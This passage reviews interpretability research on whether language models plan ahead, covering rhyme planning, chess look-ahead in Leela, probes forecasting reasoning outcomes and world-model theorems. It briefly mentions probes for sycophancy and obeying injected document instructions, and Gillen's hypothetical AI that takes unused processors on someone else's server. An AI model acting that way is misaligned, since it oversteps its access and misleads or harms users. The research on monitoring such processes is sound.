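*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI, a method that trains a model to match its hidden states to those it has when it reasons in writing. The task was a chain of calculations in which each step needed the previous result and a new input. With two or three steps, every intermediate result was readable from the hidden states in turn. On longer chains, the model did not work through the whole sequence, even though it had enough hidden steps to do so. Only the later intermediate results were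 readable, and the model combined them with the last input just before it answered.

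## Evidence that models anticipate what comes later

Latent look-ahead training gives a model targets several tokens ahead, while ordinary training gives it only the next token as a target at each position. Yet the hidden states of ordinarily trained language models often contain information about text the model has yet to write, and in some cases the model uses that information.

### Why next-token training rewards anticipation

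The next token often depends on what comes later in the text. A writer chooses "an" because "accountant" follows, and a chess player chooses a move based on the replies it allows. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model predicting the next move in a written chess game will do better if it works out how the opponent would respond.

There is also a less obvious incentive, because later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones through attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how this affects training by imagining that each position i has its own copy θ_i of the weights. The gradient is then

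Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j

where ℓ_j is the error in the prediction made at position j. The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i itself. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i so that it helps a later prediction, even if it does nothing for the next token.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why early hidden states are useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something early because later positions will need it, although the current prediction doesn't. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that best serves the current prediction also happens to help later ones. To measure the difference, they trained "myopic" models without the terms for j > i. This training doesn't reward pre-caching, so any drop in performance shows how much pre-caching contributes.

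In one artificial task, the model received a random number x at each position. It usually had to repeat that number, but with probability p it had to give the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A two-layer model can do this easily by computing sin(10x) as each number arrives and adding up the stored values when the sum is required. Normally trained models did this even when p was 1%, although about 90% of the stored values were never needed. Their error was at most 0.096, while the myopic models had errors of 0.97 or more. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

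Pre-caching was much less important in ordinary text. A myopic model the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for a normal one, so its perplexity was about 13% higher. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of earlier hidden states without any incentive to prepare them, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts. However, Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the same trend in informal experiments at the AI company Conjecture, but gives no figures.

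Weight sharing is a third way for a model to acquire information that it doesn't need to predict the next token. All positions use the same weights, so a computation that training rewards at one position also runs at others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measured this effect in a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Weight sharing contributed more than pre-caching to the model's representations of squares that had no effect on which moves were legal next. So when a probe finds information about later text in a hidden state, the model may not have computed it there for later use.

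Ordinary pretraining also doesn't reward a model for steering the text, because the text already exists and choosing a different token cannot make the rest easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this training "consequence-blind". To predict a chess player's move, a model may still have to work out the move's consequences, but it doesn't have to choose its own tokens for their effects. Reinforcement learning can reward such choices, because the reward depends on what the model itself writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that such training may put more pressure on models to plan. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" as its next input, so the mistake doesn't affect the text that follows.

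### Four questions for each case

Researchers have reported anticipation in poems, programs, chess and written reasoning. We can compare these cases by asking four questions. Do the hidden states represent the later event? Does the model use that representation? Does the representation depend on an action, so that a different action would change the predicted result? And does the same mechanism work in more than one domain?

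A successful probe addresses only the first question, and its result can still be misleading. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, but the task requires no planning. Interventions can be used to answer the second question. The third question is the most relevant to predicting consequences.

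### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

The Anthropic team that traced the Dallas question also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. One prompt ended with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. This suggests that it didn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

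When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In another test, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, this kind of change had an effect only when made at the line break. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

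The model therefore represented the later word and used it, at least in these poems. It is less clear whether that representation was conditional on an action. The team changed the ending and found that the words leading up to it adapted. Evidence for consequence prediction would show the reverse, that changing the opening words changes the ending the model represents. Keeping two candidate endings active is also different from working out what each possible opening would lead to.

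### Readable at the line break, but often unused there

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in three families of open models. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, which was about eight tokens away on average, and they did so more accurately in larger models. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

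Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, although probes could detect the rhyme there. In these two models, only replacing the hidden state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. They evidently kept using the hidden state at that word while writing, rather than the one at the line break. The Llama model is more than twice the size of the Gemma model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

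Small models may select the rhyme even later. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, activated a feature for "around" at each token of a poem in Gemma 2 2B. Activating it at the last token before the rhyme raised the word's probability to 46%, but activating it anywhere else left the probability near 0.00000005. The paper at first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. According to a July 2026 correction, the line break has no causal effect in Gemma 2 2B or in the other model tested, Llama 3.2 1B. An intervention that works only at the last token before the rhyme doesn't show that the model planned the line around that rhyme.

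Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?* and reached a more positive conclusion. They computed the average difference between hidden states for two rhymes and added it at a single position, usually the last word of the first line. This changed the rhyme in all the models. By itself, that is weak evidence of planning, because the next line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A model that selects its rhyme only at the end of that next line would also respond to the change.

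Their stronger evidence comes from the words before the rhyme. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward a rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model complete the rest. It often produced the rhyme they had steered it toward, about as often as it produced the original rhyme when completing lines written without steering. The words before the ending had therefore made that rhyme more likely.

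*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a less favourable result for Qwen-3 models. Steering changed the final rhyme in about 40% of couplets for the larger models. But when the model supplied only the last word, still under steering, it produced the new rhyme about equally often after the steered words and after the original ones. The steered words therefore showed no sign of making the new rhyme easier to reach, although continued steering could hide a modest contribution from them because it pushes the model toward the new rhyme whatever the line says. Maar and colleagues avoided this problem by removing both the steering and the first line, so their test is probably more sensitive.

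### A noun decides its article

Choosing "a" or "an" requires anticipation over a much shorter distance. On prompts that call for "an", Qwen-3 14B usually chose correctly, while the two smallest models in the family always wrote "a". According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suppressing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. Strengthening them made "an" more likely, even in the medium-sized models that often got the article wrong.

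The same paper describes models that could work out a number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb before it. In the prompt, there were five dogs and four of them went away, and the models had to continue after "Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction, yet they produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

Maar and colleagues found that steering a model at the question mark of a question could also change the article ("a" or "an") in its answer. When they steered from a noun such as "eye" toward one such as "heart", the answer changed and the model used "a" more often. This worked in all 23 models, so anticipating a later word isn't limited to poetry. However, the attention heads that carried the rhyme in Gemma2 9B contributed little to answering questions, where a different head was important.

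### Planning one token and improvising the next

Even within one task, a model may anticipate some tokens and not others. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a procedure to tell the difference. It looks for features that meet two conditions:

- The feature promotes a particular token that the model will write later.
- Weakening the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and makes the later token disappear from the output.

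They call it improvisation if a feature promotes a later token but has an effect only just before the model writes that token. They leave a case undecided if the intervention turns the output into nonsense, or if the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model may simply be attending to it there.

Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions. Some features responded to the sounds in "grab it" and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to", and together they led to "habit" only at the last step. The rhyme was good, but there was no sign that the model had chosen it in advance, so we can't infer planning from the quality of a poem.

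The model did plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1 because it counts from zero. When the model was about to write a comma, which was useful only because of what would come after it, a feature for the later "1" was already active. Weakening the feature made the model close the bracket instead, so the program didn't specify which element to sort by and failed its test.

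In another example, the model normally wrote the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. Weakening a feature for "2" made it write an incorrect recursive program instead. Nainani and colleagues traced this feature back to the word "find" in the task description. If the task said to "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the hidden state at "find" could not yet contain a plan for this particular formula, because the causal mask prevents it from depending on later words. The feature may have favoured digits or formulas more generally.

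Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvisation on similar problems, and from one token to the next. The version without instruction tuning solved the problems that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. It still showed some planning, so Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improved an ability the model already had.

In the sorting example, the model represented a later token in the program's text and used it to choose the current one. These experiments don't test whether the model predicts a consequence of running the program, which would require it to represent the sorted list, or the error message if the sorting failed.

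### Chess moves that have not happened yet

Chess is closer to consequence prediction, because what a player can do next depends on the moves before it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a program that searches through possible continuations. The paper examines only the program's neural network, which looks at one board and rates every legal move in a single forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer. Each of the 64 squares is a sequence position, and there is no causal mask, so every square can attend to every other.

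"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn separately. A simple probe of Leela's hidden states before the first move could identify the best third move with 92% accuracy.

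To test whether Leela used this information, Jenner and colleagues changed each board slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied the hidden state of one square from the altered board into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

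They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In over 10% of the puzzles, setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the moves available to knights, bishops and rooks, and may help work out what a piece could do from its new square.

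Leela therefore represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. Some evidence also suggests that the representation is conditional on an action, because the rook's move to h4 gives checkmate only after the knight's sacrifice and the pawn's capture. However, Leela could have learned to recognize this kind of position and its typical moves, without working out the board that results from each move.

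*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides better evidence on this point. Cruz examined 609 puzzles with two promising sequences of moves. Disturbing the squares involved in one sequence often made Leela choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if Leela connected each first move with its continuation and compared the two sequences. The result doesn't show that Leela represents the complete board after every move. In both studies, changing the hidden state at the square of the opponent's reply had little direct effect, although Cruz's probes could read some information about the reply.

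Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still higher than for an untrained network. The results depended strongly on the kind of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Positions with such captures made up 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, compared with 47% before they selected the difficult ones. Their averages therefore mostly reflect positions in which Leela's look-ahead is unusually easy to detect.

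The network shows that a transformer can learn to look several moves ahead within one forward pass. But it was trained only on chess and has a separate position for each square, so the result doesn't establish whether language models do the same, even those that, like Astra, solve most chess puzzles without written reasoning.

### Reading a final answer in advance

Other studies try to predict where a model's written reasoning will end up. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested Llama-3.2 3B on ten multiple-choice mathematics questions. They restarted the reasoning from many points and recorded how often the model reached each answer. A probe then had to predict these frequencies, o, from the hidden state at the same point. They scored its prediction q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

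Σ_a o(a) log(o(a) / q(a))

which adds up over all answers a and is zero for a perfect prediction.

The probe's score was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. But any model could find clues about the final answer in the text written so far. Zur and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B as it read Llama's reasoning. This probe scored 0.19, so most of the information was available from the text alone. The scores may differ because Llama's hidden states contain extra information about what it will do next, or because Gemma is a smaller model and represents the text less well.

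In one question, a shop makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. Partway through its reasoning, Llama wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and from then on it almost always ended with a 3% loss. Changing its hidden states before that word could often steer it to the correct answer, but changing them afterwards almost never did. Across the tokens of this one solution, steering tended to work better where the model already had a higher chance of answering correctly (a correlation of 0.57).

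This doesn't show that Llama uses the forecast found by the probe. The researchers took their steering direction from hidden states late in the reasoning, when the answer had probably already appeared in the text. The direction may therefore represent that answer rather than a forecast of a later one.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of information. They studied four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusing a request, flattering the user and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each sentence of the reasoning, they had the model finish its response ten times and counted how often the behaviour occurred. A probe could use the hidden state at the end of a sentence to predict whether the behaviour was more likely than not, with 64% to 91% accuracy depending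 on the model and behaviour. A probe trained only on final answers, where the behaviour was already visible, was much worse at predicting it during the reasoning.

Small differences in wording could change the outcome. In one example, a model had a 70% chance of complying with a request after starting its reasoning with "Okay, so I need to", but only a 40% chance after starting with "Alright, so I need to". A reader would be unlikely to foresee this consequence of the model's word choice.

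Kortukov and colleagues used their probes to influence the models without changing any hidden states. At each step, a program had the model write several possible next sentences and kept the one with the best probe score for the desired behaviour. This changed how often the behaviours occurred, with almost no loss of text quality. The predictions are conditional on an action in a limited sense, because each depends on which sentence the model writes. But the program compares the sentences, and only after the model has written them. The experiment doesn't show that the model compares possible sentences before it writes, or that it uses the information the probe detects. The probes also predict the model's own later behaviour rather than an event in the outside world, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each of the six behaviours.

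## Whether one general process predicts consequences

Most of the evidence on anticipation comes from one kind of task at a time, such as rhymes, chess or short programs, so it doesn't show whether a language model uses one general process to predict consequences or many separate ones. This matters for oversight as well as for theory, because developers could monitor a single process or try to switch it off, but if there were hundreds, researchers would have to find each one separately.

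### What would count as one process

A general process for predicting consequences would apply a single learned transition rule, T(s, a), to every subject, and the predicted result would influence what the model does. Only the situation s and the action a would change with the subject. The same rule would predict where a ball hidden under a cup is after someone swaps cups 2 and 5, what happens if a program tries to delete a locked file, and how a friend will react if you repeat their secret.

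A model could instead have a separate predictor for each subject, such as cups, files or friends. Each would predict real consequences, but damage to one would leave the others intact, and a new subject would need a new predictor.

A system can also act well out of habit, like the program that plays Pong by repeating moves that won before. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism and gives natural selection as its main example. Spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but natural selection produced this behavior without any prediction that it would. Because natural selection works without prediction, human genes did not adjust when people began to use birth control.

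The term "world model" is too broad to separate these cases. Zhu points out that people use it for simulators, video generators and models of how a system changes, and that one can even view a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a world model. In this sense, a system with only habits would have a world model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same feature to add 6 and 9 in plain sums and in journal citations. A shared feature like this could help the model predict consequences in many subjects, even though its function is addition. Some overlap between subjects is therefore not enough to show that one general process predicts consequences. The shared part would have to be specific to working out what an action leads to.

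A system can follow a chain of events from one subject into another without using one general process to predict them. In Arbital's example, a chess move wins a tournament, the prize money pays for a rental car, and the car gets someone to the supermarket to buy milk. Separate predictors for chess, money and driving could handle this if they shared a common format for results, so that each could use the result of the one before.

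### Obstacles that nobody planned for

In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue with a writer named Matt, Jeremy Gillen argues that real competence requires real planning. He places algorithms on a spectrum. At one end, a program repeats a memorized sequence of actions, and at the other, it works backwards from a desired outcome to the action most likely to produce it. Programs in between memorize increasingly abstract patterns, which let them cope with situations that resemble their training.

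Gillen's test is what he calls robust planning, which keeps working when completely new obstacles appear. Stored plans help least then, because none of them fits and the system must also notice what stored knowledge no longer applies. He concludes that a system that overcomes many different new obstacles must be near the planning end.

Gillen's example is an AI that can carry out a novel six-month research project. It would constantly find that it lacked knowledge, look for it and revise its plan. After the AI has practised this in thousands of contexts, he expects it to do the same when it runs short of computing power and discovers unused processors on someone else's server. He claims he could find more than ten parts of any such project that differ more from the training data than this situation does.

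Matt thinks the same behaviour can come from better stored material. A chess program that searches with excellent learned evaluations plays more purposefully than one that searches with a few crude rules, although its search is no more sophisticated. In a language model, memorized evaluations, behaviours and habits of thought could combine into something that looks like planning. The mixture could also vary by subject. A system might choose chess moves by looking ahead and jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

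Matt adds that a general search procedure would still work unevenly if it couldn't reach all of the model's knowledge. Some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. Such a model could more easily plan how to convince Cruise that it knew his mother than how to convince her that it knew her son. Gillen replies that strategies for finding missing knowledge, such as thinking of related things or considering where to look it up, don't depend on the topic.

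Part of this dispute is about what "consequentialist" means. Gillen applies the word to any algorithm that robustly overcomes new obstacles, so Matt's combination of habits would count if it worked well enough. Gillen also expects the first dangerous systems to be as messy as biological ones. His argument therefore supports the claim that a competent agent must somehow take consequences into account, but it gives little reason to expect a single mechanism to do this for every subject.

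### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a precise claim of a similar kind. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules don't change over time, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and picks its actions without randomness, based on a goal and the history so far.
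- The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between several such sequences. For example, a robot may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm.
- For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If these conditions hold, an outsider can estimate the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s' just by watching which actions the agent chooses for different goals. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

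|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1), the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 101. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best rate must handle goals about nine times as long for the same error bound to hold.

The proof uses a bet. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a green button and then have the door open more than k times. The robot must choose a button before it starts pushing. If k is 50, green is the better choice, and if k is 90, red is. A good agent switches from green to red when k is near 70, so the experimenter can learn the probability from the agent's button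 choices alone.

The full theorem requires competence at every goal up to a certain length, but the proof uses only about n goals like this. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last condition, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error.

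The result doesn't cover every agent. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent only has to meet goals with its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Even a far-sighted agent doesn't have to learn about very rare outcomes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. For the proof to apply to a random agent, the agent must achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that far fewer goals are enough, each a choice between only two sequences.

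Both versions still require that the agent can get from any state to any other. That excludes actions nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and the consequences of these actions often matter most.

The theorem treats the agent as a function from goals and histories to actions, whatever happens in between. If a language model writes 10,000 tokens before it acts, the function includes all of those forward passes and the text itself, so the theorem doesn't show that a single pass contains the model of the environment. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

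The theorem also does not imply one mechanism. A table with a good action for every goal and history would meet all the conditions, and the experimenter could recover the same probabilities from it. No real network has room for such a table, since the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their length, so a capable agent must generate its choices from something more compact. But the theorem applies to one environment at a time, so a system with one compact model for chess and an unrelated one for file systems would meet the conditions in both.

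### Good predictions from inconsistent models

A network can also predict well without a consistent model of even one subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Given a starting point and a destination, the models had to produce the route. Nearly all their turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs. Probes identified the current intersection from that model's hidden states 91% of the time.

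Legal moves are weak evidence, however. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination is also the same. They also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, to simulate detours, and checked whether the model could still complete a valid route.

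| Training routes | Score for recognizing the same place | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Detours are new obstacles in Gillen's sense, and the models trained on efficient routes failed on them, as he would expect of stored plans. But the model trained on random walks handled most detours even though it failed to recognize the same place half of the time. The street map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. This fits Matt's view that a system can be fairly robust without a clean model underneath.

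The difference between the models came largely from the data. Examples of only good routes don't show where bad turns lead. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, found something similar when they trained Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, on plans for tasks such as stacking blocks. Models trained on varied random actions generally recovered more of the rules than models trained on optimal plans. Probes could detect from the hidden states whether an action was possible and whether certain facts about the blocks were true. In some models, the hidden states separated possible from impossible actions even though the output probabilities separated them poorly, so testing only a model's output can underestimate what it represents.

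Vafa and colleagues also tested existing language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. It scored 0.21 for consistency, where a consistent model would score 1.

A later study looked at what happens when a model has to use its knowledge for something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional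 to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was close to Newton's, and three didn't include the distance at all. When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found the correct law every time.

An Othello model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. It had kept only the information about the board needed to predict the next move. That is a poor basis for predicting consequences, because two boards that allow the same moves now can lead to very different positions later.

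These results are good evidence that networks can cover one subject with a patchwork of rules, but weaker evidence against a general process in large language models. A model could use the same process for every prediction and still make errors because its knowledge is wrong, so such errors don't show that it has several mechanisms. The orbit model was also small and trained only on orbits.

Vafa and colleagues tested three large reasoning models of early 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was surely in all three models' training data, but they weren't told that the numbers were forces. They may have failed because they didn't identify which rule applied, which even a general predictor would have to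 do first. The test covered only five solar systems, and stronger models may do better.

### Whether a search fits into one pass

habryka and dxu disagree about a narrower question, whether a network can search through possible futures within one forward pass. dxu also points out that AlphaZero's network can guide much larger searches than those it learned to imitate, and that its play keeps improving. dxu infers that reasoning that works up to a certain length rarely stops working just beyond it, and expects the same of language models that imitate human reasoning.

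habryka doubts the comparison. AlphaZero learned from the results of a search, whereas a language model learns from text, which leaves out most of the writer's thinking. A person may look something up or think for an hour between two words. Pretraining also gives a model no reason to write itself reminders of the original problem.

Evidence since then supports part of each argument. The chess network Leela uses later moves to choose the current one within a single pass, as dxu would expect of a network that has learned from search. But AlphaZero's success with larger searches came from running the network many more times, which is not possible inside one pass. Li and colleagues at MIT trained transformers to track rearrangements within one pass, and most did badly on sequences longer than those in training. Reasoning may therefore extend better across passes than within one.

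habryka's point about pretraining has lost some of its force, because developers now train models by reinforcement learning on the results of long written solutions. habryka had predicted that even a little of this training would teach a model to remind itself of the problem. It mostly rewards better use of text, though, so it doesn't show that any search has moved into a single pass.

GPT-6 Astra is the best reason to think that a model could do more than a trivial search without writing out its reasoning. However, its time horizon without writing is far longer on competition mathematics than on the Tower of London puzzle. One general predictor would not obviously produce such a large difference, though the puzzles may also require more sequential steps than the mathematics. A fairer test would use tasks from different subjects that require the same number of sequential steps and use facts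 the model knows equally well.

### A general process in the text

A model may also have a general process that works only when it writes. The model would describe the situation, propose an action, write down its consequences, compare them with those of the alternatives and then choose. Each pass would need to do only a small part of this, so the model could plan very well even if it could hardly plan within one pass. Gillen acknowledges that if models plan robustly by reasoning in writing, "There's a whole other algorithm running on top of the LLM", and it need not generalize the way the network does.

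Text is well suited to a general process because it can describe any subject in the same format, which the chain from the chess move to the milk requires. Once a model has written "White wins the tournament", later passes can work out what the prize money will buy, even if they use different knowledge from the passes that analysed the chess position.

Researchers have built agents that work in this way. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model receives the current state s_t of a game, a candidate action a_t and the rules as the agent currently understands them, G. It first writes out its reasoning C and then predicts the next state and the reward:

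(C, s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) ~ p(· | s_t, a_t, G)

The agent can write a prediction in ordinary sentences for each possible action and choose between the predicted results. This procedure meets the definition of a general process for any game whose rules the agent can write down. However, the researchers designed the procedure, so the agent doesn't show that language models reason this way without being told to.

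The main limitation is the size of the state. For example, an agent can't write out the full memory of a running program after every instruction. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains agents to write a short summary of the consequences they expect before they act, because predicting every detail of the environment token by token would take too much computation. A summary is useful only if it includes what matters for the choice, and the model has to judge what matters before it has worked out the details.

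The number of possibilities is another limitation. An agent that considers 10 actions at each of 5 steps has to describe more than 111,000 situations, which takes over 5 million tokens at 50 tokens each. In practice, it can write out only a few branches and needs some other way to choose them. Matt's learned habits provide one, so although the written procedure may be general, the choice of actions to consider comes from experience in each subject.

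*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) describes a quicker method for simple environments, in which a small network predicts the next state without writing it out. Given a language model's internal representations of an action and of a situation, such as "Block A is on B, Block C is clear", the network returns a representation of the result. The true next state was among its top five candidates 99.7% of the time, and each prediction took about 0.17 milliseconds. The network also chose the right state from a list more often than GPT-5.4 did. So the language model's representations contain enough information for the prediction. But a separate network had to be trained to make it, so the experiment doesn't show that language models contain such a component themselves.

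Evidence is mixed on whether writing provides what a single pass lacks. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file system, writing helped Qwen3-8B keep track of the locks, but it didn't help Qwen3.5-9B. A general procedure in the text also doesn't show how the model computes each step. For example, the model may produce the sentence "the deletion will fail because the file is locked" from associations that apply only to files. In that case, the model would organize its predictions with a general procedure but use many narrow processes to make them.

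To explain a choice, a written prediction must also influence it. Models sometimes keep writing after their answer has settled, and a prediction written at that point comes too late to affect the choice.

### An experiment that would decide it

The most direct test would be to find the part of the network that predicts consequences in one subject, disable it, and see whether predictions also fail in unrelated subjects.

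Researchers would need questions from several subjects with little shared vocabulary, such as file permissions, chess, cooking and friendship. Each question would describe a situation and an action and ask for the result, and all would require the same number of steps. Each would have a control question that uses the same facts and number of steps but involves no action. For example, the model might have to say what happens if a program deletes a certain file and, in the control, which group of files that file belongs to. The researchers would use only the file questions to search for the component that predicts consequences, so that they couldn't simply pick one that happened to matter in every subject. They would also have the model choose between actions, to find out whether its choices depend on the predictions.

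| Result of disabling the component | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Predictions fail in all subjects, and the control questions are unaffected | One general process |
| Only predictions about files fail | Separate predictors |
| Predictions and control questions fail in all subjects | A shared part that supports reasoning or language in general |
| Predictions fail, but the model still chooses well | Choices that come from habit |

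As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether one general process predicts consequences. The closest is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about people. The models had to give each answer as the next token, without written reasoning.

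Every task consisted of pairs of almost identical prompts with different correct answers. In one physical task, a calm lake reflects sunlight but a ploughed field absorbs it. In a social one, taking credit for someone's work makes them angry, but helping them with a flat tyre makes them grateful. Han and colleagues estimated each feed-forward neuron's importance by multiplying the difference between its activity on the two prompts by how strongly its activity affects the choice between the two answers. They then disabled the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task by giving them the activity they would have had on the other prompt in the pair, and measured how much accuracy fell on all the other tasks.

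| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Fall in accuracy in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Vocabulary differences alone don't seem to explain the division. GPT-2 also represents the meanings of physical and social words, but it cannot solve the reasoning tasks, and only its neurons for language were separate from the rest. In the larger models, the three kinds of reasoning also had largely separate neurons.

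The best available evidence against one general process within a single pass comes from disabling the neurons for physical reasoning. Working out what sunlight does when it hits a lake and working out how a colleague feels after losing credit both resemble predicting a consequence. If the same component did both, disabling those neurons should have done much more damage in the other areas than it did.

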